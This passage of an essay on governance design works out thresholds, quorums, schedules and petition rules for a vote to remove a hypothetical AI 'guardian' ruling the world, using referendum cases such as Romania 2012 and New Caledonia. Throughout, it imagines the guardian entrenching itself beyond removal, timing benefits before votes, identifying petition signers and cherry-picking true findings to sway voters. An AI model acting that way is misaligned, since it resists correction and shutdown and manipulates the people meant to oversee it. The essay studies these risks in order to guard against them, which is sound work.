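Let E be the harm done by a wrongful ending and C the harm done by a wrongful continuation. Suppose that, once the votes are in, the probability that the guardian ought to go is P. Ending its rule then has an expected cost of (1 − P) × E, and keeping it has an expected cost of P × C. Ending is the better choice when

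P ≥ E / (E + C).

If the two errors are equally harmful, P has to reach 50 percent. If a wrongful ending is ten times worse, P has to reach about 91 percent. These thresholds are levels of confidence, not shares of the vote, and converting one into the other depends on how informative a vote is.

If voters' errors were independent, even a small lead would be strong evidence. Suppose that 1,001 voters are each right 60 percent of the time and that, before the vote, the guardian is as likely to be bad as good. Each additional vote in the lead for ending its rule multiplies the odds that it is bad by 1.5. A lead of seven, or 504 votes to 497, is then enough to justify ending its rule, even if wrongly removing a good guardian is ten times worse than wrongly keeping a bad one. The required share is 50.3 percent, and with billions of voters it would be even closer to one half. A large difference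 in harm between the two errors therefore does not by itself justify requiring a large supermajority.

It does once voters share their errors, as in the earlier example of voters who follow one broadcaster. Suppose that the share voting to end its rule averages 60 percent when the guardian ought to go and 40 percent when it ought to stay. In both cases the share follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, however many people vote. With even odds before the vote, the share t that should be enough to end the guardian's rule is

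t = 1/2 + ln(E/C) / 20,

where 20 is the gap between the two averages (0.2) divided by the square of the standard deviation (0.01).

| Harm of a wrongful ending relative to a wrongful continuation | Share of votes needed to end the guardian's rule |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 73% |
| 10 times | 61.5% |
| 3 times | 55.5% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One third | 44.5% |
| One tenth | 38.5% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The worse a wrongful ending is compared with a wrongful continuation, the higher the bar for ending the guardian's rule should be. When a wrongful continuation is worse, the bar falls below one half, and in this example 38.5 percent of voters can end the guardian's rule. This rule is equivalent to a renewal vote in which the guardian needs more than 61.5 percent to stay, so the ratio of harms determines both the percentage and which kind of vote to hold.

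Raising the bar from 50 to 61.5 percent in this example cuts a good guardian's risk of removal from 16 percent to under 2 percent, but it raises a bad guardian's chance of surviving from 16 percent to 56 percent. The bar also depends on people's starting beliefs. If they begin with only a 10 percent probability that the guardian is bad, the formula adds 11 points to every row of the table, so the people who write the mandate can raise the bar considerably just by being optimistic about the guardian.

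### When the guardian's power grows

The table treats the two harms as fixed. But a guardian might spend its early years acquiring factories, sensors and influence, until a vote could no longer remove it. A mistake that voters could have corrected ten years later would then be permanent.

Suppose that a wrongful ending does 10 units of harm. Keeping a bad guardian for another term does 1 unit if voters can still remove it at the end of the term, and 100 if they no longer can. With no chance that it will entrench itself, the bar for ending it is 61.5 percent, as before. If the chance is 9 percent, the expected harm of keeping it is about 10 units, and the bar drops to 50 percent. The bar is about 46 percent at a 20 percent chance, and about 42 percent at a 50 percent chance. Even a modest risk of permanent rule can therefore push the bar below half, which means the guardian needs a majority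 to stay in power.

Dependence on the guardian raises the bar. If human agencies forget how to detect an engineered virus, wrongly ending the guardian might do 50 units of harm instead of 10. With a 50 percent chance of entrenchment, that brings the bar back to almost exactly one half. A mandate that keeps human institutions working therefore also makes a lower bar safer.

The founders would have to write any reduction into the mandate at the start, because by the time people agree that the guardian has become too powerful, it may be powerful enough to stop them from changing the rules.

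### The argument over a high bar

One argument for a high bar is that a majority may last only a week. A frightening broadcast or a bad harvest could push opposition to 52 percent, and if nobody can rebuild the guardian afterwards, people will have lost their protection because of a temporary change in opinion. People also make long-term plans that depend on this protection. In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, Posner says that even Schwartzberg accepts some bias toward the status quo for this reason. She would create it by slowing majority decisions, for example by requiring a second majority vote after an interval. Posner objects that this manipulates majority rule to get the same bias.

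The case against a supermajority is that it would protect the guardian, whereas constitutions usually use supermajority rules to protect people from whoever governs. If ending the guardian required 60 percent of the vote, the guardian would need to keep only a little over 40 percent of voters content and could let conditions deteriorate for everyone else. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023), which applies Schwartzberg's work to the removal of an American president, similarly argues that a supermajority rule lets a minority preserve an arrangement that has lost the community's general support.

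How high to set the threshold depends largely on whether the minority has more to fear from the guardian or from its absence. A bare majority that ends the guardian's rule also removes the protection of those who voted to keep it. But if the guardian has gone wrong, the majority has no other authority to turn to, because the guardian rules everywhere. The earlier calculation suggests that a high threshold is easier to defend in the guardian's first years, when people could still reverse a mistaken decision to keep it.

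How the threshold is chosen also affects whether people accept it. The Institute for Government's *A Second Independence Referendum* considers a rule that Scottish independence would need at least 55 percent of the vote. It warns that the rule could make the referendum seem illegitimate to supporters of independence, and recommends that the parties agree on any such rule rather than leaving the British government to decide alone. The equivalent for a guardian would be to get its likely opponents to agree to the threshold before launch. If the builders chose it alone, a majority that voted to end the guardian but fell short of the threshold would see little legitimacy in it.

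### Turnout and approval quorums

Even a 60 percent requirement would let a small minority of the world end the guardian's rule if almost nobody else voted. Quorums are meant to prevent that. A turnout quorum requires a minimum share of eligible voters to take part, while an approval quorum requires a minimum share of all eligible voters to vote for the change.

Suppose there are 100 eligible voters and a turnout quorum of 50 percent. If 45 vote to end the guardian's rule and 10 vote to keep it, turnout is 55 percent and the guardian leaves. If the 10 supporters stay home, turnout is 45 percent and the guardian stays. The supporters win by not voting, which voting theorists call the no-show paradox. An approval quorum of 40 percent of eligible voters prevents this, because the 45 votes to end the guardian's rule meet it whether or not the supporters vote.

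A renewal vote reverses the incentive. If 45 people in an electorate of 100 want to keep the guardian, 10 want it gone and the turnout quorum is again 50 percent, the 10 opponents can end everyone else's protection by staying home, because turnout then falls short of the quorum.

A turnout quorum can also undermine the secret ballot, because when the guardian's supporters stay home, almost everyone who votes is voting to end its rule. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, warn that quorums can compromise secrecy in this way and so allow political and social pressure on voters. A guardian with sensors in every street could compile a fairly accurate list of its opponents by recording who went to the polls.

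An approval quorum acts as a supermajority requirement that rises as turnout falls. If 40 percent of eligible voters must approve the change, half of the votes cast are enough at 80 percent turnout. The change needs 62.5 percent of the votes at 64 percent turnout, and 80 percent at 50 percent turnout. Anything that keeps people at home, such as a storm or a transport failure, therefore makes the guardian harder to remove.

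### Scotland, Romania and Italy

According to Sceptical Scot (2018), the United Kingdom has used a special threshold only once, in the devolution referendums of 1979. Creating a Scottish Assembly required the support of 40 percent of the electorate. "Yes" won 51.6 percent of the vote, but turnout was 64 percent, so the plan had the support of under 33 percent of the electorate and failed. The highest share in any counting area was 36.4 percent, in Central, according to Queen Mary University of London. Scotland did not vote on devolution again until 1997. A similar delay would keep a guardian in power for another 18 years after a majority of voters had asked it to go.

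Romania's 2012 referendum is closer to a vote on ending a guardian, because it concerned the removal of a ruler. Parliament suspended President Traian Băsescu that July, and about 88 percent of those who voted in the referendum wanted him removed. But turnout was 46.2 percent, and the law required more than 50. OSW's *Romania* (2012) reports that the Constitutional Court declared the referendum invalid, that Băsescu was to return to office, and that his opponents called the outcome unfair and undemocratic.

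Băsescu's party had told its supporters to boycott the vote, because their turnout could have made the result valid. According to the count published by IFES, an organization that supports elections, 7.4 million people voted for removal and 0.94 million against. The referendum fell about 690,000 voters short of the quorum. If that many more of the president's supporters had voted against removal, he would have lost office by a wide margin. The votes for removal came to 40.5 percent of registered voters, which would just have met an approval quorum of 40 percent.

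The two sides had also spent five years changing the threshold to suit themselves. Parliament dropped it in 2007, just after suspending Băsescu for the first time, and a government led by his party restored it in 2009 (Bucur 2012). A new majority tried to drop it again in summer 2012, but the court held that it still applied. The argument then moved to the voter roll, which the governing alliance considered out of date and too long. On the day the court met to rule, the ministry that had organized the vote told the judges it could not guarantee the number of people on the lists. If about 1.4 million names did not belong on the roll, the referendum had met the quorum. A mandate with any kind of quorum would likewise depend on an accurate list of billions of people, updated for recent deaths.

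Italy held five referendums in June 2025, four on workers' protections and one on cutting the residence requirement for citizenship from ten years to five. Only about 30 percent of voters took part, well below the required majority, so all five failed. Shelton (2025) reports in *Italy* that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, who opposed the measures, went to a polling station to announce that she would not vote and urged her supporters not to vote either. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* mentions lack of interest as another cause, and reports that only two of ten such referendums in thirty years reached the quorum.

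Italians have since proposed several changes. *Modifiche all'articolo 75 della Costituzione* (Italian Senate, 2025), a bill from that same June, would change the quorum and require more signatures to call a referendum. *Modifica all'articolo 75, quarto comma, della Costituzione* (Italian Senate, 2025), a citizens' bill that reached the Senate in November, would abolish the quorum, so that a majority of valid votes decides. Its sponsors argue that a lower quorum would still reward boycotts, and that where political control is strong, even a proposal's supporters would be afraid to be seen voting.

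Constitutional referendums in Italy have no quorum. When the government held one on its judicial reform in March 2026, opponents had to turn out to defeat it, and they won with nearly 54 percent of the vote. Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026) gives the turnout as 55.7 percent. Voters may have cared more about the courts than about severance pay, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What quorums do to turnout

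More systematic evidence indicates that turnout quorums often reduce turnout. In *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008) examined all referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries then in the European Union, and found that a turnout quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points.

*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models two campaigns that spend money to bring out their supporters. In the paper's example, both campaigns spend equally when there is no quorum, and expected turnout is 50 percent. With a quorum of 40 percent, the side defending the status quo stops spending and hopes that low turnout will invalidate the vote. Expected turnout falls to 35 percent, which is too low to meet the quorum, although expected turnout without a quorum would have been high enough. With a quorum above about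 49 percent, neither side spends anything and nobody votes. A lower quorum can help the reformers. At 25 percent, they respond by campaigning harder, and their chance of winning rises from 50 to 59 percent.

In *What are the best quorum rules?*, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019) tested such rules on 216 students in Heidelberg. The students voted in groups of nine, in which some were assigned to favour change and the others the status quo. Each student who voted lost a random amount between 0 and 100 points but received 25 points, which stood in for a sense of civic duty. Students received 425 points if their side won. The researchers compared no quorum with a turnout quorum of four voters, an approval quorum of three votes for change, and a rejection quorum, under which four votes for the status quo preserve it even if five people vote for change. The table gives the probability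 that the status quo wins under each rule.

| Preferences in the group of nine | No quorum | Turnout quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for status quo, 3 for change | 89% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 for status quo, 4 for change | 66% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
| 4 for status quo, 5 for change | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 for status quo, 6 for change | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

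The turnout quorum made the wrong result more likely in every row. It discouraged supporters of the status quo from voting, which sometimes invalidated the vote and sometimes let a minority that wanted change win. The approval quorum added a steady four points to the status quo and barely affected turnout. An earlier experiment by the same three researchers had found that approval quorums also reduce turnout, but its participants had no reason to vote out of duty.

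The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reached a similar view from experience. Its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) advises against both turnout and approval quorums. Its main objection to turnout quorums is the no-show paradox. If 48 percent of the electorate support a proposal and 5 percent oppose it, the opponents can defeat it under a 50 percent quorum by not voting. Turnout quorums also create a temptation to falsify the turnout figures. An approval quorum may make change excessively difficult, and a majority that wins the vote but misses the quorum will feel robbed.

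As an exception, the code accepts an approval quorum or a special majority for matters of fundamental constitutional significance, such as secession or a change of political system. Ending a world ruler would surely qualify. The exception does not cover turnout quorums. The code also advises against changing the basic rules less than a year before a vote. Romania would have avoided some of its trouble by following this advice.

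### Combinations for a guardian

A turnout quorum is hard to defend for either kind of vote, since it rewards a side for staying home and exposes the side that votes. Several other combinations of majority and quorum rules are defensible, though each has a drawback.

The simplest design is a simple majority with an approval quorum of 25 percent. If 8 billion people may vote, at least 2 billion of them must vote to end the guardian's rule. The quorum cannot block a majority when turnout is above 50 percent, so a result like Scotland's would stand. It would still prevent a small, determined faction from dismissing the guardian while everyone else ignored the vote. However, this design does not protect a large minority. A 51 percent vote would take the guardian away from the other 49 percent, and only a confirming second vote or a slow handover would lessen the harm to them.

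Raising the requirement to 60 percent of votes cast, with the same low quorum, suits a new guardian that people could still remove later and whose sudden absence would be very dangerous. People who choose this rule accept that a bad guardian will more often survive a vote, and that they may live for some years under a ruler that most voters have rejected.

A rejection quorum protects the minority differently. Suppose a simple majority can end the guardian's rule unless 40 percent of all eligible voters vote to keep it. This makes no difference until turnout passes 80 percent, because up to that point 40 percent of the electorate is at least half of the votes cast. At very high turnouts it works like a 60 percent requirement. People who want protection have to vote for it openly, as a group, instead of benefiting from others' absence. But the quorum greatly favours the status quo when opinion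 is close, as the Heidelberg groups showed, and a guardian that could add friendly voters to the roll would reach 40 percent more easily.

A renewal vote by simple majority with no quorum is the safer choice for a guardian whose power is growing. But the guardian's rule lapses if a war or a failed count prevents a result, so the guardian's enemies have a motive to cause either.

The founders could use these rules in stages. For example, ending the guardian could require 60 percent of the vote for the first 15 years and a simple majority for the next 15, after which the guardian would have to win renewal votes to continue. This schedule would fit the changing balance of harms better than any single rule, but only if the founders correctly guess how fast the guardian will gain power and how well human institutions will hold up. If they guess wrong, a guardian that people still badly need could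 lose its first renewal vote in year 30 with 49 percent support.

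## When the vote is held and who can call it

A schedule of changing majorities, like the one above, also needs a rule for when people vote. The mandate can set the dates in advance, let people call a vote by petition, or require a vote after a specified event, such as the guardian breaking a promise.

A vote held on a fixed date is the hardest to block, because nobody has to ask for it. Officials can still postpone it by citing an emergency, and the guardian knows years ahead when it most needs to be popular. A petition can force a vote at any time, but whoever checks the signatures can reject them, and a determined minority can force one vote after another. An event trigger links the vote to evidence about the guardian, so much depends on who decides whether the event has happened.

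### The arithmetic of repeated votes

Suppose a good guardian has a 5 percent chance of losing any one vote, as in the earlier example, and that the votes are independent. A single loss is enough to end it, and its chance of losing at least one of n votes is 1 − 0.95^n. Over 50 years, that chance is 92 percent with yearly votes and 23 percent with votes every ten years.

Longer gaps between votes protect a good guardian but also keep a bad one in power longer. If a guardian goes bad at a random moment and voters remove it at the next opportunity, it stays in power for an average of six months under yearly votes and five years under votes every ten years. If each vote has only a 60 percent chance of removing a bad guardian, the averages rise to 1.2 and 11.7 years.

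A rough formula balances the two errors. Let p be a good guardian's chance of losing a vote, E the harm of a wrongful ending, r the chance per year that the guardian goes bad, and c the harm of one year under a bad guardian. If voters always remove a bad guardian at the next vote, holding votes every T years costs about pE/T + rcT/2 per year, which is lowest when

T = √(2pE / (rc)).

With p at 5 percent and r at 1 percent, the best gap between votes is ten years if a wrongful ending does as much harm as ten years under a bad guardian. If a wrongful ending does as much harm as a hundred such years, the best gap is about 32 years. The formula assumes harm builds up steadily. If a bad guardian needs only two years to make itself irremovable, a vote held every ten years will come in time in one case out of five.

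The mandate could keep the votes yearly but require opponents to win twice. Whenever the guardian lost a yearly vote, people would vote again three months later, and its rule would end only if it lost both. If the two votes are independent, a good guardian that loses each vote 5 percent of the time has a 0.25 percent chance of losing both in a given year, and about a 12 percent chance of being removed within 50 years. A bad guardian that loses each vote 60 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of losing both in a given year.

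| Schedule | Good guardian removed within 50 years | Average time a bad guardian stays |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 92% | 1.2 years |
| Every ten years | 23% | 11.7 years |
| Every year, with a confirming vote | 12% | 2.5 years |
| Every ten years, with a confirming vote | 1% | 23 years |

On these numbers, yearly votes with confirmation do better on both counts than single votes every ten years. But the two votes are unlikely to be independent. If a forged video or a bad harvest turned people against a good guardian in March, they may well feel the same way in June. Suppose a good guardian that has lost the first vote has a 50 percent chance of losing the second. Its risk of losing both is then 2.5 percent a year, or 72 percent over 50 years. The gap between votes has to be long enough for people to check whatever decided the first one. Three months might be enough for a forged video,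 but probably not for a bad harvest.

The results of votes in different years are unlikely to be independent, which makes a good guardian less likely to be removed over time. If half of all good guardians are so well liked that they never lose, and the other half have a 10 percent risk of losing each year, the average risk is 5 percent. Yearly votes would then remove about 50 percent of good guardians in 50 years, compared with 92 percent if every good guardian had an independent 5 percent risk each year.

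### The first vote

Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to derive a term much shorter than Goertzel's 200 years. *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, begins with the principle that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. Jefferson concluded that a society's decisions bind it only until a majority of the adults who could have made them have died. He took the naturalist Buffon's record of 23,994 deaths, imagined a society in which that many people were born each year and died at those ages, and calculated that half of its adults at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and called enforcing a constitution for longer "an act of force, and not of right".

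By this standard, Goertzel's term is more than ten times too long. But the standard fails if the guardian abolishes involuntary death, because the founding majority might never die, and then the mandate would never expire. The mandate could instead last until people who were adults at the launch are a minority of living adults. If nobody dies and the number of adults grows by 1 percent a year, that takes about 70 years.

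Jefferson also considered the objection that a power of repeal leaves each generation as free as an expiry date would. He answered that this would be true if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but that no form of government allows this. People can't assemble themselves, he argued, and factions capture public councils and bribery corrupts them, so a law that expires is easier to control than one that people have to repeal. His argument favors renewal votes over ending votes, and it is stronger when applied to a guardian, which could put many more obstacles in the way of repeal than an 18th-century faction could.

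In his reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison worried that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision would create harmful factions. A government that needs a positive decision to continue past a set date also risks an interregnum, a period with no government. He added that the living inherit benefits as well as burdens, so a debt taken on to repel a conquest may fairly pass to descendants whom the victory also protected. A guardian could protect descendants in much the same way, which might justify asking them to pay for it but is a weaker reason for making them obey it.

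For a guardian, the interregnum is the most serious of these objections. If the guardian's rule lapsed as soon as a count failed, there might be nobody watching the laboratories the next day. Madison mentioned that new acts, passed before the term ended, could keep laws in force. A mandate could likewise require each renewal vote to be held two years before the guardian's rule was due to lapse, leaving time to repeat a failed vote.

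Voters also need a record to judge. Suppose the guardian has a 10 percent chance of being bad, a bad guardian has a 20 percent chance each year of doing something visibly wrong, and a good one never does. After one clean year, the chance that the guardian is bad is still about 8 percent. It falls to 3.5 percent after five years and to about 1 percent after ten. A vote in the first year would mostly measure how people felt about the launch. Waiting helps only if a bad guardian is careless, because a patient one would behave well until nobody could remove it.

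If the first vote comes too late, people may no longer be able to govern themselves. A woman who ran a disease surveillance office at 30, just before the launch, will probably have retired 35 years later, along with nearly everyone else who did that job without the guardian. Younger people may have trained in exercises, but none will have handled a real outbreak without the guardian's help. A first vote 10 to 20 years after the launch seems a reasonable compromise. Jefferson's 19 years falls within that range, though he arrived at it for other reasons.

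Goertzel thought people should get a feel for the machine before giving it too much power. The founders could therefore grant the guardian limited powers for five years and require a vote before granting the rest. People would then hold their first vote while they could still easily refuse.

### Petitions

Between scheduled votes, a petition would let people act when they learn something alarming. Venezuela's 1999 constitution let 20 percent of voters call a recall vote on an elected official once half the term had passed. The same halfway rule would bar petitions against Goertzel's AI nanny for a century. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) describes what happened when opponents of President Hugo Chávez tried to use petitions against him.

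In November 2002, opponents of Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez collected almost 1.6 million signatures for a non-binding vote on his rule. The Electoral Council accepted the petition, but the Supreme Court overturned the decision, ruling that the council had not been legally formed. The court then appointed a new council with a pro-government majority. In February 2003, 2.8 million people signed a petition for a binding recall. The organizers waited until the midpoint of Chávez's term in August to submit it, but the new council rejected it because people had signed before then.

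The council supervised the third attempt itself. It opened 2,700 signing stations for four days, and nearly 3.5 million people signed. It then ruled 375,000 signatures invalid and said it could not verify another 1.2 million. Those signers had four days in May 2004 to return and confirm their signatures, and more than half did, which was enough to trigger the recall vote. Carter (2004) mentions in *Trip Report by Former U.S. President Jimmy Carter on Venezuela* an assurance that the council would not, "as in the past", search for technicalities. Chávez won the vote that August with more than 59 percent.

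By then the signers' names were public. Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, had posted them on his website, saying citizens could use them to check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. Chávez warned on national television that the name, identity number and fingerprint of everyone who signed against him would go on record. A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." In 2004 the names went into Maisanta, a database of all 12.4 million registered voters that recorded whether each had signed the third petition and whether they took part in certain social programmes. After the vote, the software spread throughout the public sector.

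Hsieh and colleagues matched the lists to national household surveys, for a sample of 145,937 people. The pay gap between signers and non-signers was roughly constant until 2004, then moved against the signers. In the published version, *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011), they estimate the loss at 5 percent of earnings and 1.3 percentage points of employment. Signers differed from other voters in income and education, so they might have lost ground under Chávez anyway, but the steady gap before 2004 makes retaliation the more likely explanation.

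A guardian could identify who had signed a petition for a vote even if the names weren't published, and fear of punishment might keep people from signing even if it never punished anyone. Instead of collecting signatures, human officials could secretly ask 10,000 people, chosen at random from the whole world, whether they want a vote. The mandate would require a vote if at least 20 percent said yes. Sampling error would usually be under one percentage point, and no one would have to come forward as an opponent. But a guardian that learned who was in the sample would have only 10,000 people to persuade.

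How often people may petition for a vote matters more than how many signatures they need. With a threshold of 5 percent, a small group of committed opponents could force a vote every year, and a good guardian would again face a 92 percent chance of removal within 50 years. Taiwan's election law bars recalls during an official's first year in office, and an official who survives a recall can't face another that term. Legislators took office in February 2024, and campaigners began filing petitions against members of the opposition Kuomintang within days of the bar's expiry a year later. They forced recall votes on 31 legislators by collecting signatures from at least 10 percent of the voters in each district, but voters kept all 31 in July and August 2025.

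The signatures showed that many people felt strongly, but gathering them is much easier than winning a majority. Every legislator who survived a recall vote was also protected from another for the rest of the term. Under a similar rule, the guardian's supporters could petition for a vote in a year when it was popular, win easily, and prevent its opponents from calling another for years. A mandate could prevent this by starting the waiting period only after a vote that opponents had requested, but someone would then have to tell real opponents from supporters posing as opponents. It would be simpler to allow one petition vote between each pair of scheduled votes and accept that supporters will sometimes use it up.

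A ban on petitions in the early years is harder to justify for a guardian than for a legislator. A new legislator needs time to learn the job, but the first year may be when people can most easily remove a bad guardian. Founders who want to bar petitions until there is a record to judge should at least let a serious breach of the mandate trigger a vote from the first day.

### Votes triggered by an event

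A breach gives people a reason to vote beyond the passing of a date. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the guardian is bad. A bad guardian breaks a listed promise in 30 percent of years, and inspectors wrongly find a breach by a good one in 1 percent of years. After a finding of breach, the chance that the guardian is bad is

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.77.

A good guardian would face such a vote about once a century. Voters would be more hostile than usual, but even if they removed it in 30 percent of these votes, its risk of removal over 50 years would be about 14 percent. A bad guardian that kept every listed promise would never face a vote this way, so the mandate would still need fixed dates for votes.

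It is better to trigger a vote on events that the guardian controls, such as refusing an inspection or missing a deadline to train human epidemiologists, than on a plague it was supposed to prevent. If a plague triggered the vote, terrorists could force one by releasing a virus, and people would be voting in the middle of an epidemic. Hostile inspectors could still provoke a refusal, for example by demanding that the guardian publish the recipe for a virus it had intercepted, so a human court should decide whether a breach has occurred.

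Northern Ireland has an event trigger for a vote on leaving the United Kingdom. Under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, a British minister, may order a poll on joining a united Ireland, and must order one if the minister thinks a majority of those voting would probably favour joining. The minister must wait seven years after each poll before ordering another, down from ten under the *Northern Ireland Constitution Act 1973*. The waiting period overrides the duty, so if opinion clearly changed two years after a poll, the minister could not order another for five more years.

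According to Nyatanga (2026), in *‘Off the Table’?*, the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the minister may weigh the public interest when deciding whether to use the power to call a poll, but that the duty to call one applies even if he thinks a poll would be against the public interest. Scotland has no such duty to rely on. The UK Supreme Court held in 2022 that the Scottish Parliament cannot legislate for an independence referendum unless the devolution settlement changes. Humanity would be in a position similar to Scotland's if the mandate required the guardian's permission for a vote.

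Northern Ireland's rule still depends heavily on one person's judgment. In August 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, said that a unity referendum was "off the table". Nationalists accused him of trying to remove a right guaranteed by the Good Friday Agreement, and the Secretary of State, Chris Bryant, then explained that Burnham had meant only for the present. The Irish Times' *‘Unsatisfactory’ that British minister responsible for calling Irish unity poll, says Martin* (2026) reports that the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, objected to leaving the decision to a British minister. The schedule to the Act does not say what evidence should persuade the minister that a majority is likely, so a minister who opposes a referendum can easily remain unpersuaded. The minister also decides who may vote and what the question is.

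A mandate could use the same trigger but leave no discretion about whether to hold a vote. For example, it could require a vote if at least three of five independent survey organizations found, in two successive years, that most people wanted the guardian gone. It could also set in advance who could vote and what the question would be, so that whoever called the vote could not shape it.

Combining triggers would cover more of the ways a guardian can fail, but a good guardian would also face more votes that it could lose. With a scheduled vote every ten years and one petition vote allowed in between, people could vote up to ten times in 50 years, even without a breach. At a 5 percent risk each time, a good guardian would have a 40 percent chance of losing at least one. Requiring a second vote to confirm each defeat would cut the chance of removal to about 2.5 percent if the votes were independent.

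### Choosing the day

Even when the right to a vote is secure, someone may still have to choose the date, and New Caledonia's independence votes show how much can depend on that choice. Agreements in 1988 promised the territory a vote within ten years. Fisher (2021) recounts in *Uncertainties as New Caledonia Prepares for Its Final Independence Referendum* that by 1998 all parties feared the vote would bring back the violence of the 1980s, so they postponed it for another 20 years in the Nouméa Accord. The Accord allowed up to three votes, with the second and third held only if voters had rejected independence in every earlier one. Supporters of independence therefore needed to win only once, as a guardian's opponents would.

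The table gives the results as reported in The Strategist's *France under Pacific scrutiny after New Caledonia referendum impasse* (2021).

| Vote | Against independence | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.7% | 81% |
| 2020 | 53.3% | 85.7% |
| 2021 | 96.5% | 43.9% |

One third of New Caledonia's congress could call the third independence referendum, and pro-independence members did so in April 2021. But they did not control the date, because under French law, as published by the Gouvernement de la Nouvelle-Calédonie, the French cabinet summons the voters and sets the question after consulting the territory's government.

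Fewer than 10,000 votes had separated the two sides in 2020, so both cared about the timing. Loyalists, who wanted to stay with France, asked for a vote as soon as possible, arguing that uncertainty was hurting the economy. Independence leaders wanted October 2022. Fisher points out that delay favoured them, because more young indigenous Kanaks would reach voting age while few new Europeans could join the restricted roll. According to Asia Pacific Report (2021), the French overseas minister, Sébastien Lecornu, rejected late 2022 and chose December 2021, in line with a consensus that the vote should not overlap with France's election campaigns.

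Then Covid-19 spread through Kanak communities. The independence parties asked for a postponement, citing the deaths and the long Kanak mourning rites, and when France refused, they called on supporters not to vote. The boycott could not invalidate the result, since a majority of the votes cast was enough, but it deprived the result of authority. President Emmanuel Macron declared that a majority had freely decided to stay French. *New Caledonia's Election to Set the Stage for New Talks With France* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the independence movement has never accepted the outcome.

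A later deal, the Bougival Accord, would have created a Caledonian state within France but ended independence votes. AFP's *New Caledonia holds first local vote after years of political deadlock* (2026) reports that the main pro-independence group rejected it. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 another party, the Union progressiste en Mélanésie, also considered the accord finished.

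France and the independence parties wanted different dates, and each had a plausible reason. A guardian, or officials who depended on it, could always find reasons as good as these. Suppose that opposition to the guardian averages 52 percent but varies from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 3 points. On a date fixed in advance, the guardian survives a simple majority vote about 25 percent of the time. If it can choose whichever of four quarters has the lowest opposition, and opinion in each quarter is independent of the others, it survives about 69 percent of the time.

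Fixing the date removes that choice, but the guardian can still arrange events around it. It might release a cure for dementia a month before the vote, or uncover a terrorist plot in the final week. Each act would be good in itself, so a ban on propaganda would not cover it. A leaked American embassy cable from Venezuela (WikiLeaks, 2004) reported that focus groups attributed Chávez's recovery in the polls to social spending, among other causes. The cable does not show that he timed the spending to the recall vote, and outsiders would have just as much trouble establishing a guardian's motive.

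Auditors could check whether the guardian announces unusually many benefits just before a vote. If it announced 40 major benefits in ten years, about two should fall in the last six months before a vote. Seven or more would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. A careful guardian could stay just under the auditors' limit, so the mandate should also require it to report every discovery to human officials on completion and let them decide when to release it. In an emergency, a human court could postpone a vote once, for at most six months, but the guardian should have no power to ask for a delay.

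Unpredictable dates would make it harder for the guardian to prepare. Officials could roll dice in public each month and call a vote with a probability of 1 in 120, so that votes came every ten years on average. The guardian would then have to govern as if a vote might come any month. But there would be a 13 percent chance of going 20 years without a vote. And if the guardian went bad, the average wait for the next vote would be ten years, compared with five under a fixed ten-year schedule, because the monthly odds would stay the same however long people had already waited.

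Holding one vote per decade, in a month drawn at random, would avoid most of this. The average wait for a vote on a bad guardian would be about 5.8 years. The guardian could still predict a vote if most of a decade had passed without one. Voters would also need a few months' notice to hear the arguments, which the guardian could also use. Random dates would therefore do little to stop the guardian from releasing a cure the week before the vote, but they could disrupt a campaign that took years to prepare.

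## Persuasion by the guardian and by organized groups

A guardian that cannot choose the date of a vote can still try to change what people think beforehand. It could answer their questions truthfully, choose which truths they hear, shape their daily lives so that they like the guardian, or deceive them. A mandate can forbid some of these methods much more easily than others.

### What a mandate can forbid

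Deception is the easiest form of persuasion to ban, because inspectors can compare what the guardian says with records it does not control. They will still miss lies about things only the guardian can observe.

Selection is harder to ban because every answer leaves something out. Suppose human inspectors hold 100 true findings about the guardian, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable. Taken at face value, each favourable finding multiplies the odds that the guardian is good by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. A voter who starts with even odds and reads ten findings drawn at random will typically see six favourable and four unfavourable, and end up 69 percent confident that the guardian is good. If the guardian picks the ten, all will be favourable, and the voter will end up 98 percent confident without reading anything false. A voter who knew how the guardian had picked them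 would learn very little, since even a bad guardian could probably find ten favourable findings. The mandate can't demand complete answers, but it can let inspectors or a lottery decide which findings go into the public summary.

A guardian also becomes popular by governing well, and nobody would want to forbid that. But it might also win support by giving every household a friendly companion or teaching children mostly about the disasters before its launch. The mandate could require it to work through human agencies that put their own names on the service, so that patients, for example, would thank the clinic instead of the guardian. But people would then underestimate what they would lose by ending its rule. A ban on providing companions and writing school lessons about itself would be narrower and easier to enforce.

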